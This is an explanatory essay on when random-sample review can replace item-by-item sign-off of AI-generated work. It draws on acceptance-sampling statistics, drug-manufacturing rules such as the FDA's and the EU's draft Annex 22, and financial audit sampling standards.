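# Checking a random sample instead of every item: when sampled review can replace item-by-item professional sign-off

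## What a random sample can show

Much professional work can't be used until a qualified person, named and accountable, signs off on it. For example, a radiologist signs the report on a scan, a doctor signs a prescription, and an accountant signs an opinion on a company's books. Under item-by-item review, a qualified person examines every output before approving it. Under sampled review, they examine only a random sample and apply the result to all the outputs.

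A lot is the set of items that one sample is used to judge. The word comes from factories, but a lot can also be a month of prescriptions or a folder of translated contracts. A defect is an item that fails the stated standard. The textbook *Statistical Quality Control* warns that such an item can still work well enough, because specifications often include a margin of safety.

According to *What is Acceptance Sampling?* from NIST, the US standards agency, inspectors sample when testing destroys the item, or when checking every item would cost too much or take too long. The US military sampled bullets in the Second World War because testing a bullet uses it up. Reviewing AI-generated work, such as a contract, doesn't destroy it, but checking every item takes too long.

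### Output against reviewers

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. Midway through, the chief technology officer told staff to double their output with AI, measured in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they join the product. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5 times. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that drew a written comment from a human fell from about 39% to about 21%. The company had routed work around its human reviewers rather than drawing a random sample, so the changes people did read are poor evidence about the ones they didn't. Developers reversed no larger a share of changes than before, but He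 and colleagues treat this only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

Other firms have let the queue grow instead. Average review time rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days after firms adopted AI coding tools, according to figures from the Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton reported in TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, summarises a later version of their paper covering 655 firms, where approval took 56.1% longer, reviewers commented more, and bug reports per developer did not change significantly. So reviewers at those firms were reading carefully but falling behind. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and Woodruff suspects that firms paying for engineering analytics are more disciplined than most. Hiring may not help much, since people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the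 reviews.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes Anthropic's prediction that human review "will become the bottleneck to AI development" if staff cannot review code as fast as its model Claude writes it.

How much this matters depends on what each check costs. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, contrasts work where checking costs much less than producing, such as pulling fields out of documents, with work that depends on judgement, where checking costs nearly as much as deciding. For the first kind of work, a tool pays for itself even if someone reviews everything. For judgement work it does not, and the temptation to sample is strongest there.

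Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the constraint on review as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs that need review in a period, L is the reviewer time each output needs at the required depth, and C is the reviewer time available. If V × L grows by 30% a year and capacity is otherwise fixed, doubling the number of reviewers covers 2.6 years of growth. Naito calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis and means it for fields where anyone may submit, such as patents and court filings. A hospital whose caseload sets the volume may well keep up.

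Naito's remedy is to cap what comes in. Sampled review works on the same inequality by limiting how much is checked. If a reviewer examines only n outputs, the load is n × L, and for the most part n doesn't have to grow along with V.

### The arithmetic of a clean sample

Suppose a share p of the items in a very large lot are defective, and a reviewer draws n items at random. Each draw avoids a defect with probability 1 − p, so the chance that the whole sample is clean is (1 − p)^n. If 1% of the items are defective, a sample of 100 comes up clean 37% of the time, so a clean sample of that size is weak evidence that the rate is below 1%. With a sample of 299, the chance of a clean result drops to just under 5%.

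If a random sample of n items contains no defects, the 95% upper bound on the defect rate is the value of p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. This is the highest defect rate still compatible with a clean sample at 95% confidence. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is close to 3/n. This approximation is called the rule of three.

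Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule of three to surgeons who were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or lost limbs from a damaged blood vessel. Every series they looked at had an observed rate of zero, but the upper bounds ran from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, depending on the number of patients. The rule also applies to documents. *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet* (2010) gives the example of a proofreader who finds no typos in 20 pages and can conclude only that fewer than 15% of pages contain one.

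A random sample of 299 items with no errors supports the claim that the error rate is under 1%, and 2,995 such items support a claim of under 0.1%. Lowering the limit tenfold takes about ten times as much reading. The workload is manageable at 1% but burdensome at one in 100,000, where the reviewer needs some 300,000 clean items.

The 95% confidence level means that a lot with 1% defects would produce a clean sample of 299 at most one time in twenty. The true rate may be well below 1%, or even zero. A single defect among the 299 raises the bound to about 1.6%, so the sample no longer supports a claim of "under 1%". Factories handle this by fixing an acceptance number, the largest number of defects in the sample at which they still accept the lot, and by drawing a larger sample to allow for it. These conclusions assume that the sample is random and that the reviewer recognises defects. Neither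 is safe to assume with AI output, whose errors often come in clusters.

### Why "review 10%" means so little

The formula (1 − p)^n does not include the size of the lot. Lot size matters somewhat when the lot is small, because the sample is then a noticeable share of the whole, but beyond a few thousand items the required sample hardly grows. Ruling out a 1% defect rate takes 225 clean items from a lot of 500, 294 from a lot of 10,000, and 299 from a lot of a million.

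A rule that fixes a percentage gets this backwards. Here is what a clean 10% sample supports at 95% confidence, by exact calculation for each lot:

| Items in the lot | Items in a 10% sample | Most defects the lot could still hold | As a share of the lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 26 | 13% |
| 2,000 | 200 | 28 | 1.4% |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 28 | 0.14% |
| 200,000 | 20,000 | 28 | 0.014% |

The number of defects that could remain is nearly the same in every row, but 28 defects among 200 items is a very bad rate, 14%, and the same number in a larger lot is a much lower one. Checking a tenth of the smallest lot therefore rules out almost nothing of interest, while the reviewer of the largest lot has read 20,000 items, probably far more than the purpose required.

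Checking a fixed percentage of each batch is a mistake because it lets bad small batches through much more often than equally bad large ones. *Statistical Quality Control* describes inspecting a fixed 5, 10 or 20% as common before modern sampling plans, and calculates the result for lots in which 4% of items are defective. A 10% sample with no defects allowed accepts such a lot 81% of the time when the lot holds 50 items, 42% when it holds 200, and less than 2% when it holds 1,000. The textbook notes that a producer with 4% defects would have a strong motive to submit lots of 50. Anyone who delivers AI-generated work under a "10% of each batch" rule has the same motive to keep the batches small.

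Pooling can also hide a high error rate in one department. If a sample of 299 items drawn from a whole organisation's output contains no errors, it supports the claim that under 1% of that output is wrong. A department that produces 0.5% of the items could get every one of them wrong without contradicting that claim.

### Releasing, measuring, validating

People draw samples for three purposes. The arithmetic is the same in each, but the conclusion travels a different distance.

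An inspector releasing a lot, or batch of existing work, checks a sample and then accepts or rejects the whole lot. NIST stresses that the purpose of sampling is to make this decision, not to estimate the lot's quality. The decision requires only a short inference, from the sampled items to the rest of the same lot.

Measuring a worker or system over time means sampling from ongoing output. If a hospital rereads 40 of each radiologist's reports every quarter and finds no errors in one quarter's sample, the upper bound on that radiologist's error rate is about 7%, which is too high to be reassuring. Four years of clean quarters make 640 reports and lower the bound to under 0.5%, provided the radiologist's work has stayed the same. That is a mild assumption for a radiologist in mid-career, but a serious one for an AI system whose supplier replaces the underlying model twice a year, because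 each replacement arguably sets the count back to zero.

Validating a method means testing it before anyone relies on it, so the conclusion has to apply to outputs that do not exist yet. For drug manufacturing, the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) 2011 guidance defines process validation as gathering data that establish "scientific evidence that a process is capable of consistently delivering quality product". Validation runs from process design, through trial batches that have to show reproducible results, to monitoring during routine production. Drug makers use samples to validate the process, to decide whether to release a batch, and to monitor production. As BioProcess International's *Top 10 Changes in FDA's Process Validation Guidance* explains, even when validation succeeds, a trial batch that a company wants to sell must also meet the ordinary release criteria, and monitoring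 must continue.

Validation, release and measurement are easier to confuse outside factories. A law firm that tries an AI tool on 299 old contracts and finds no errors has validated it for contracts like those. That test doesn't justify releasing next month's contracts without review, since they may come from a different client and involve a different kind of deal. Radiology departments recheck a sample of reports to measure their readers' performance, but a radiologist has still signed every report. Utah's pilots of AI prescribing start with full review to validate the AI, then move to a monthly sample to measure its performance.

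Timing matters as much as purpose. Review can happen before an output takes effect (pre-release) or afterwards (retrospective). If a pre-release sample is bad, reviewers can hold back the whole lot, including defects that weren't in the sample. A bad retrospective sample can lead to a recall, a correction, or closer checks on the next month's work. The difference may be tolerable for code, because developers can often reverse a bad change within the hour, but patients will already have taken the tablets by the time a retrospective review finds a defect.

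### Estimating a rate and finding the errors

Suppose an AI system writes 100,000 letters to patients, and checking each one takes five minutes. Checking them all would take over 8,300 hours. Checking a random sample of 299 would take about 25 hours, and if all of those are sound, the hospital can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the letters are defective. This is an efficient way to estimate the defect rate, but almost 1,000 letters could still be defective, and the reviewer would not know which ones.

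If the true error rate is 0.5%, the lot contains 500 bad letters, and the sample would still contain none of them 22% of the time. Otherwise, the reviewer will usually find one or two and can correct them. After those corrections, an average of p × (V − n) defects remain, where p is the error rate, V is the lot size and n is the sample size. That is nearly all of them when the lot is much larger than the sample. A 10% sample catches about a tenth of the defects in a lot of any size, because the share caught depends on the fraction of items checked, whereas the precision of the estimated error rate depends on the number checked.

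Rejecting lots that fail a sample may do little to improve the quality of accepted lots. *Statistical Quality Control* gives the example of lots of 50 from a process that makes 4% defective items. The inspector checks 5 items from each lot and rejects the lot if any of them fails. The inspector rejects 18.5% of the lots, but the accepted ones are still 3.6% defective. All the lots came from the same process, so chance mostly determined which ones were rejected.

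To find errors, a reviewer has to look where they are likely to be. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) formalizes this. In each round, an AI system proposes a decision with a confidence score, and the auditing policy decides whether a reviewer checks it. An error counts against the policy only if nobody checked the decision. The aim is to keep the share of such errors below a chosen level with as few audits as possible. In the scheme proposed by Bodkin and colleagues, auditors pick important pieces of AI research work and question the people responsible, without AI assistance, on whether they understand it; a failure stops development of that piece. Well-chosen checks catch more errors per hour than a random sample. But the raw failure rate among the selected items no longer estimates the rate across all items, because someone chose them for being doubtful or important.

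Naito argues that in high-loss fields, what people can tolerate depends on the absolute number of serious failures, which rises if volume grows faster than the error rate falls. A bound stated as a rate doesn't limit that number as volume grows. On the same 299 checks, "under 1%" allows almost 1,000 defects in 100,000 items and almost 10,000 in a million. I think Naito is right, and this is the main reason to be wary of carrying a sample size over from a small operation to a large one. It is less decisive as a reason to keep item-by-item review, because the fair comparison is with the review that people actually carry out. At the company that He and colleagues studied, a human approved about half of all changes without comment. Some of those reviewers no doubt read every line, but the records don't show which ones. A reviewer with 299 items and 25 hours at least has time to read them.

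## How factories judge a lot by a few units

Telephone manufacturing gave sampled review its statistical basis. In the 1920s Western Electric made equipment for the Bell System, which ran most of the US telephone network, and its inspectors could not check every part. Harold Dodge and Harry Romig of Bell Telephone Laboratories used probability theory to decide how large a sample to take and when to reject a lot. In *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (1929), they claimed that their method "places a definite barrier in the path of material of defective quality" at the lowest inspection expense.

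To set the barrier, the buyer names a defect rate so bad that a lot at that rate should rarely be accepted. Suppose the rate is 5%, and the buyer will tolerate a 10% chance of accepting such a lot. Many plans meet this condition, because a larger sample can allow more defects. Dodge and Romig chose the plan that required the least checking on average. When a lot failed, inspectors checked every remaining item and replaced the defective ones, so a plan that often rejected sound lots could require a lot of checking even if its samples were small. The average number of items checked per lot is n + (N − n) × R, where N is the lot size, n is the sample size and R is the chance of rejection. The table shows this average for lots of 3,000 with a normal defect rate of 1%. Every plan in it has about a 10% chance of accepting a lot with 5% defects.

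| Sample size | Acceptance number | Chance of rejecting a 1% lot | Average items checked per lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0 | 36% | 1,120 |
| 77 | 1 | 18% | 600 |
| 132 | 3 | 4% | 260 |
| 184 | 5 | 1% | 215 |
| 209 | 6 | 0.5% | 225 |

The smallest sample requires the most inspection overall, because it sends more than a third of ordinary lots to full inspection. A sample of 184 requires the least. A reviewer of AI output who checks 299 items and allows no errors has the same problem. If the system's true error rate is 0.2%, one-fifth of the 1% limit, the sample will contain at least one error, and the system will fail, 45% of the time.

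Western Electric used tables built on this reasoning for about fifteen years before the Bell System published them. Dodge and Romig (1941), in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, credited the tables with notable savings in inspection and fewer rejections. Under double sampling, the inspector takes a small first sample and draws a second only if the first is borderline. Inspectors could use the tables without doing any calculation, which mattered to Dodge. The American Society for Quality's biography quotes his advice, "If you want a method or system used, keep it simple!" (ASQ).

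### From the army's tables to ISO's

The Second World War spread the method beyond the telephone company. *The Continuing Evolution of the Military Standard 105D Sampling System* (1982), published by Bell Laboratories, traces the military's sampling plans to the need to assure the quality of wartime material, and names Dodge as a leading contributor to the system's later form. The Defense Department issued MIL-STD-105A in 1950, and the standard had reached version E by 1989, according to Quality Magazine. Civilian buyers also adopted it widely.

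The US Department of Defense cancelled its military sampling standard on 27 February 1995. ASTM's *Preservation of the Military Standards for Acceptance Sampling* attributes the decision to a federal policy of preferring standards written by voluntary bodies where practical, rather than to any failure of the statistics. The cancellation notice referred buyers to ANSI/ASQC Z1.4. ANSI's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1993) describes that standard's tables as completely compatible with the military ones. The same system also became the international standard ISO 2859-1.

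ISO approved the final draft of its revised version in December 2025, according to *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1* (Vandenbemden, 2026). ISO's editors had introduced errors that needed correcting before publication, and the new edition was still unpublished in April 2026. It drops the printed operating characteristic curve for each plan and gives users a method for drawing their own.

### One plan, worked through

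To use the tables, the buyer and supplier first agree on an acceptable quality level (AQL), the worst average defect rate they will treat as satisfactory. For an AQL of 1% and a lot of 1,201 to 3,200 units, the table gives a sample of 125 and an acceptance number of 3 at the ordinary inspection level. The inspector accepts the lot if the sample contains three or fewer defects and otherwise rejects it.

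The chance of acceptance is the sum of the chances of finding 0, 1, 2 or 3 defects in 125 draws. If 1% of the lot is defective, those chances are 28%, 36%, 23% and 9%, which makes about 96%. Repeating the sum for other defect rates traces out the operating characteristic curve:

| True defect rate of the lot | Chance that the inspector accepts it |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99.6% |
| 1% | 96% |
| 2% | 76% |
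| 3% | 48% |
| 5% | 12–13% |
| 8% | under 1% |

An ideal plan would accept every lot with a defect rate of 1% or less and reject every worse lot, but only a perfect inspection of every item can do that. With a sample, the chance of acceptance falls gradually as the defect rate rises, so both the producer and the buyer bear some risk of error. The producer's risk is the chance that the buyer rejects a lot of acceptable quality, about 4% here. The consumer's risk is the chance that the buyer accepts a lot of unacceptable quality. If the buyer defines 5% defective as unacceptable, the consumer's risk is about one in eight.

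Statisticians can also choose the risks first and then find a plan that meets them. Grubbs (1949), in *On Designing Single Sampling Inspection Plans*, looked for the plan with the smallest sample that would accept 95% of lots at a good defect rate and reject 90% at a bad one. With 125 items and an acceptance number of 3, the good rate is about 1.1% and the bad rate about 5.3%. The sample must be much larger when the two rates are closer together. Separating lots with 1% defects from lots with 2% at the same risks takes roughly 1,240 items and an acceptance number of 18.

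A lot accepted under an AQL of 1% can have more than 1% defects, though the AQL is easily misread as a guarantee that it doesn't. If an inspector finds three defects in a sample of 125 and accepts the lot, the 95% upper bound on its defect rate is about 6%. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is under 1% would take a sample of 299 items with no defects. The AQL mainly protects the supplier, by ensuring that lots at the agreed quality usually pass. What happens after a rejection protects the buyer against mediocre lots.

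### What happens after a bad lot

The standards treat a series of lots from one supplier as evidence about that supplier. Inspection starts at the normal level and tightens if the inspector rejects two of any five consecutive lots. For the plan above, the sample stays at 125 but the acceptance number falls from 3 to 2. The supplier returns to normal inspection after five accepted lots in a row. If the inspector rejects a total of five lots under tightened inspection before then, the buyer stops accepting lots by sample until the supplier has fixed the process. After a long clean record, the sample can drop to 50. Vandenbemden reports that the new ISO edition adds skip-lot inspection, in which a supplier with a good record has only some of its lots sampled.

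These rules catch a bad supplier quickly. At a steady 5% defect rate, the buyer stops sampling after seven or eight lots on average, usually having accepted at most one. Milder problems take longer to catch. A supplier with a 2% defect rate, twice the agreed level, stays on normal inspection for about ten lots on average, and about eight of them pass. Tightened inspection then rejects nearly half of the lots that follow.

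tianpan.co's *Acceptance Sampling for Agent Output*, a blog post, proposes the same system for the work of AI coding agents. One workflow's routine updates in a week would form a lot. If the sample failed, a person would review everything left in the batch and audit what the workflow had recently released. The post warns against mixing the output of different workflows in one lot, because each has its own defect rate.

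Full review of rejected lots also limits the defects that get through. With lots of 3,000 and the 125-item plan, the average defect rate after inspection can't exceed about 1.5%, however bad the supplier is. Dodge and Romig called this maximum the average outgoing quality limit. It occurs when about 2.4% of incoming items are defective, because at lower rates fewer defects enter, and at higher rates inspectors reject more lots and remove the defects item by item. The limit assumes that inspectors find every defect when they check a whole lot, which is reasonable for a missing screw but doubtful for a misdescribed clause in a contract.

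### Dodge's plan for work that never stops

Some products come off a line continuously rather than in lots, and holding them back until a lot has built up is costly. In 1943 Dodge published a plan for this case. Inspectors begin by checking every item in the order of production. Once they have passed a set number in a row without a defect, say 100, they check only a randomly chosen fraction, say one in ten. When a sampled item is defective, they return to checking every item until another 100 in a row are free of defects. They correct or replace each defective item they find.

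Inspectors check more items when the process makes more defects. If the process makes defects at a steady rate p, the long-run share of items that inspectors check is f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − p)^i), where i is the length of the clean run and f is the sampling fraction. With i = 100 and f = 1/10, inspectors check 11% of items when the defect rate is 0.1%, 23% when it is 1%, and 95% when it is 5%. For any steady value of p, the average defect rate after inspection is at most about 1.1%.

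The plan suits a stream of AI output because nobody has to decide what counts as a lot, and because whether inspectors may sample depends on the recent record. But the guarantee applies only to the average over a long run. While inspectors are checking one item in ten, about nine defects go out for every one they catch.

Dodge's plan also brings back full checking after one stray defect, even when the process is good. Dodge and Mary Torrey later published a variant that lets inspectors keep sampling after a defect unless another soon follows.

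### Why check some, if you could check all or none?

In 1943 the American statistician Alexander Mood proved a result that seems to undermine sampling. If a process produces defects at a steady rate, and each item's chance of being defective doesn't depend on the others, as with tosses of a weighted coin, then the number of defects in a sample is independent of the number in the rest of the lot. Whether a sample of 125 has no defects or six, the expected number in the other 2,875 items is the same.

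W. Edwards Deming, the statistician best known for teaching quality control in postwar Japan, concluded that a buyer should check either every item or none, depending on the defect rate. Let k1 be the cost of checking one item, k2 the cost of a defect that gets through, and p the defect rate. Leaving an item unchecked costs p × k2 on average. When p is above k1/k2, this is more than the cost of a check, so the buyer should check everything. When p is below k1/k2, the buyer should check nothing. The total cost of checking only a sample always lies between the cost of checking everything and the cost of checking nothing.

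Suppose a hospital sends out 3,000 AI-written letters a week. Checking a letter costs $5 and an uncaught error costs an average of $400 in calls, corrections and missed appointments, so the break-even error rate is 5/400, or 1.25%. The last column of this table shows the cost of sampling 125 letters and reviewing all of that week's letters if the sample has more than three errors.

| Error rate | Check nothing | Check everything | Sample 125, accept on 3 |
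|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% every week | $6,000 | $15,000 | $6,400 |
| 3% every week | $36,000 | $15,000 | $24,700 |
| 0.5% in four weeks out of five, 8% in the fifth | $24,000 | $15,000 | $8,300 |

Deming is right in the first two rows. When the error rate is a steady 0.5%, the sample costs a little and changes almost nothing. When it is a steady 3%, about half of the weeks pass by chance, and their errors cost far more than checking every item would have.

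The third row shows an unstable process. Its average error rate is 2%, above the break-even point, so applying Deming's rule to the average would mean checking everything at $15,000 a week. Sampling costs little more than half of that, because a week at 8% almost always fails its sample and a week at 0.5% almost always passes. That is within about $500 of the $7,800 someone would spend if they knew in advance which weeks were bad. Deming stated his rule for cases where every lot is better than the break-even rate or every lot is worse, so it doesn't apply to the third row.

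Mood's result also gives a test for which situation applies. If lots of N items come from a steady process with defect rate p, the number of defects per lot has a variance of N × p × (1 − p). A sample is informative about the rest of its lot to the extent that the actual variance exceeds that figure. For example, nearly all lots of 3,000 at a steady 1% should hold between 19 and 41 defects. If past lots have ranged from 5 to 200 defects, their quality differs by more than chance would explain, and a sample will help distinguish good lots from bad ones.

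Hald (1978) explains in *On the Statistical Theory of Sampling Inspection by Attributes* that the engineers who designed the main classical sampling systems, including the two types that Dodge and Romig tabulated, added restrictions to protect against outlier lots. For example, a factory might have a low defect rate for months and then receive one lot from a machine with a worn tool.

The theorem also assumes that the inspector knows p. A hospital that has just bought an AI system doesn't, and it learns a lot about the rate in later letters by checking the first 299. Once it has read several thousand letters from the same version doing the same work, it knows the rate well enough, and further weekly samples mostly confirm it. Deming's comparison then becomes the right one, at least until the supplier changes the model or the hospital starts sending a different kind of letter. Deming still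 wanted buyers who had stopped inspecting for acceptance to keep checking small samples, so that they would notice when the process changed.

When a missed defect is very costly, the rule favors checking every item even at a tiny error rate. If an uncaught error costs $50,000 and a check still costs $5, checking everything saves money whenever more than one item in 10,000 is wrong. This assumes the check catches every error. A reviewer who catches only 70% of errors prevents only 70% of the losses, so the break-even error rate for the hospital's letters rises from 1.25% to about 1.8%.

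### Drug batches: sampled tablets, unsampled records

US drug makers test only a few units of each batch, mostly because a laboratory has to dissolve a tablet to measure its strength. Under federal regulation 21 CFR 211.165, a company must test samples from every batch before release, and its acceptance criteria must include appropriate statistical limits. Even if the samples pass, 21 CFR 211.192 requires the company's quality unit, the staff with authority to approve or reject its products, to review and approve all of the batch's production and control records before release. The company must investigate any unexplained discrepancy in the records, along with any other batches that may be affected.

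Sterility testing shows why a sample can't be the only basis for approving a batch. The usual test for a large batch of injections takes 20 containers. If 1% of the batch is contaminated, all 20 will be sterile 82% of the time. Testing destroys the containers, so no sample of practical size could support a claim that only one vial in a million is contaminated. Assurance of sterility comes from validating the sterilising process beforehand, then confirming from records covering the whole batch that it went through the process at the right temperature for the right time.

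Drug manufacturers sample the physical units but review the documents in full, and the FDA has applied the full-review rule to documents that AI writes. In April 2026 it sent a warning letter to a manufacturer that had used AI to create specifications, procedures and master production records. In the letter, quoted in National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026), the FDA required an authorised person in the quality unit to review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". Michael Davis, acting director of the FDA's drug centre, has since said that the review and clearance must happen before anyone acts on the output.

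The demand is easy to defend for master production records. Workers follow the same record for every batch of a product, so one wrong temperature in it spoils them all, and the company has too few of these records to form a useful lot. The demand is harder to defend for high-volume output, such as thousands of short summaries of routine readings, but "any output" covers those too. National Law Review asks whether the FDA would accept less review of a tool with a strong validation record, and notes that quality staff have little reason to risk reviewing less while they may be held responsible for violations.

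### Europe's draft rules for AI in drug plants

European regulators have gone further in specifying when people must check an AI system's work. PIC/S's *Annex 22* is a draft addition to the European Union's rules on good manufacturing practice (GMP), which the European Commission and PIC/S, an international network of medicines inspectorates, published for consultation in July 2025. It covers AI models in critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Only models that stay fixed during use and always give the same output for the same input would be allowed in these uses. Under the draft, companies should not use generative AI or large language models for critical work. They may use them for other work if qualified staff take responsibility for checking that the outputs are suitable.

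For the models that do qualify, the amount of human checking depends on how much the company has already tested the model. If a model feeds into a person's decision and the company has tested it less than it otherwise would, the company must write the operator's responsibility into the description of the model's intended use, monitor the operator's performance as it would for any manual task, and keep records. Depending on how critical the process is, this may mean "a consistent review and/or test of every output from the model". The draft does not require such review for a fully tested model, although the company must still monitor the model's performance and watch for inputs unlike those it was tested on.

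The testing is itself a sampling exercise. The company sets acceptance criteria in advance, at least as high as the performance of the process that the model will replace, so it has to measure how well its people do the job now, which many companies may never have done. The test data must cover every relevant subgroup, such as each site or type of defect, with enough items in each for adequate statistical confidence. To support a claim of under 1% errors at each of six sites, the company would need about 1,800 items with no errors, six times as many as for all the sites pooled.

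In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari describes what goes wrong without this. A client had built an AI tool that sorted manufacturing deviations (departures from procedure) by risk. The quality team approved each classification, and each looked reasonable. A periodic review then compared results by site and showed that the tool had rated every deviation from one site as medium or low. That site did packaging, but the tool's training data came from a sterile manufacturing site. The tool gave low scores when it didn't find words from its training data, such as "sterile". Some of those deviations should have been rated high risk.

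Here, item-by-item review missed a fault that showed up when a few months of results were compared side by side. This is one consultant's account of one client, without figures, but the explanation is believable, because a reviewer who sees one medium rating has no reason to object to it. A random sample read one item at a time might have missed the fault too. The reviewers needed to group the results by site, then have someone who knew packaging reassess them.

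The main open question is whether large language models will stay excluded. The consultation drew about 1,300 comments, according to the European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026). *European GMP Regulations* (Paris, 2026) reports that many respondents opposed an outright ban and preferred rules that vary with the risk. The agency responded with a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026. Its questions to experts, listed in EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, included how much human oversight a company would still need after installing automatic guardrails, and whether for some critical decisions no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough.

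Annex 22 was still a consultation draft on 4 November 2026, when Bhandari's article appeared. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets the last quarter of 2026 as the target for giving the Commission a final text.

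## Financial audits, where one opinion is signed on sampled evidence

Auditors approve a company's accounts after examining only part of the records behind them. Victorian auditors did this too but were reluctant to admit it. A British textbook published in 1881 stated that a thorough audit should cover every transaction, and the sentence remained in the tenth edition in 1910.

In the US, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditing listed companies. Its *AS 2315* justifies sampling by weighing the cost and time of examining everything against the harm a wrong conclusion could do. If that comparison doesn't justify accepting some uncertainty, the auditor has to examine everything.

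### What the auditor signs

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) sets auditing standards in the UK. Under its *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 200* (2022), the auditor gives an opinion on whether the accounts as a whole are free of material misstatement due to fraud or error. A misstatement is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence decisions people make using the accounts. The auditor offers "reasonable assurance", which is high but not absolute. The FRC has since issued an updated edition, *ISA (UK) 200* (2025).

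The auditor's signed opinion is about totals. If a company's ledger shows that customers owe it £10 million, the auditor can give a clean opinion even if hundreds of entries are wrong, as long as their combined effect is too small to matter. The directors, who prepare the accounts, remain responsible for them after the audit.

### What the standards ask of a sample

Before sampling a ledger, the auditor sets a tolerable misstatement, the largest total error the ledger could contain without making the accounts materially wrong once errors elsewhere are added in. Under the FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), this is at most the "performance materiality", a working limit that leaves a margin for undetected errors and for small errors that add up. An auditor who thinks a £400,000 error would matter to investors might therefore use professional judgement to set the limit at £300,000.

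The sample must be large enough to reduce the risk of a misleading result to an acceptably low level, and every item must have a chance of selection. If the paperwork for a selected item is missing and no other test is suitable, the auditor counts the item as an error. The auditor must investigate the cause of each error. An error can be treated as a one-off only in extremely rare circumstances, after extra work to establish that it doesn't affect the rest of the items.

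AS 2315 requires the auditor to individually check any item for which sampling is too risky, such as one whose misstatement alone could exceed the tolerable misstatement. The auditor also has to sample from the right list. Testing recorded sales can't reveal unrecorded ones, so an auditor looking for missing sales starts from the shipping documents. Likewise, a reviewer who samples the letters an AI system wrote won't find patients who should have received a letter but didn't.

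Both standards allow non-statistical sampling, in which auditors use judgement to select items or evaluate the result, instead of relying on random selection and probability theory. Auditors who use it cannot calculate the risk that the sample is misleading. They may choose it whenever it suits the audit, but not as a way to check fewer items. The PCAOB expects a proper non-statistical sample to be about as large as an efficient statistical one, or larger.

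Uijterlinden noted in a Dutch report on random sampling in audits that a sample may be just as informative as a full check when monotony or fatigue makes the full check less careful.

### Sampling pounds instead of invoices

In monetary-unit sampling, the auditor treats each pound in the ledger, rather than each invoice, as an item. Suppose the ledger totals £10 million and the tolerable misstatement is £300,000. If the ledger is overstated by that much, 3% of its pounds are false. By the rule of three, the auditor needs 3/0.03, or 100, selections with no errors to rule out an overstatement that large at 95% confidence. Auditors usually write the calculation as ledger value × confidence factor ÷ tolerable misstatement, which here is £10 million × 3 ÷ £300,000.

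The auditor picks a random starting point in the first £100,000, takes every 100,000th pound from there, and tests each invoice that contains one of those pounds. An invoice for £25,000 has a one in four chance of selection, and any invoice above £100,000 is certain to be selected.

The weighting can make a large difference. Suppose the ledger holds 2,000 invoices and the whole £300,000 overstatement comes from two fictitious invoices of £150,000 each. Monetary-unit sampling selects both. A simple random sample of 100 invoices would include at least one of them only about 10% of the time.

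The method is much less likely to detect understatement. If the company records a debt of £90,000 as £1,000, the entry has a one in 100 chance of selection. A debt that the company leaves out of its records cannot be selected.

A confidence factor of 3 assumes that the sample has to provide all the assurance. Usually the auditor also has evidence from testing the company's controls, meaning its own checks, such as a manager's approval of each payment, and from comparing figures with what the auditor would expect. AS 2315 includes a formula for combining them:

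audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × risk that other tests miss the error × risk that the sample misses it

Suppose an auditor accepts a 5% audit risk and sets inherent risk at 100%, the worst case. If the controls would miss a misstatement 50% of the time and other tests would miss it 30% of the time, the sample can miss it 33% of the time and still meet the 5% limit. The confidence factor then falls from 3 to 1.1, and the number of selections falls from 100 to 37.

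### From one error to the whole ledger

Suppose one of the 100 selected invoices, recorded at £40,000, should have been £30,000. It is overstated by 25% and represents £100,000 of the ledger, so the auditor projects an overstatement of £25,000. Correcting the invoice removes only £10,000 of that. If the invoice had been for more than £100,000, the auditor would have counted its actual error without scaling it up, because the sample includes every invoice of that size.

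The £25,000 is a best estimate. Even with no errors in the sample, the upper bound on misstatement would be £300,000. The usual 95% calculation adds about £44,000 for this error, raising the bound to roughly £340,000. That is above the tolerable amount, so in effect the sample passes only if it contains no errors (an acceptance number of zero). With 200 selections, the same error would give an upper bound of about £170,000.

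When auditors sample whole items instead of pounds, the projection depends on the method. In an example from AS 2315, an auditor tests 50 items out of 1,000, finds $3,000 of overstatement, and scales up by the number of items to project $60,000. Auditors can also scale by value. If the 50 items were worth $60,000 in a ledger of $1 million, the error rate would be 5% and the projection $50,000. With a tolerable misstatement of $55,000, the ledger would fail by the first method and pass by the second.

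If the projected error exceeds the tolerable misstatement, the sample does not support a conclusion about the ledger. The auditor can do more testing or ask management to investigate and correct the records. When the errors share a feature, such as a location or a month, the auditor may test every item with that feature.

### How firms choose their sample sizes

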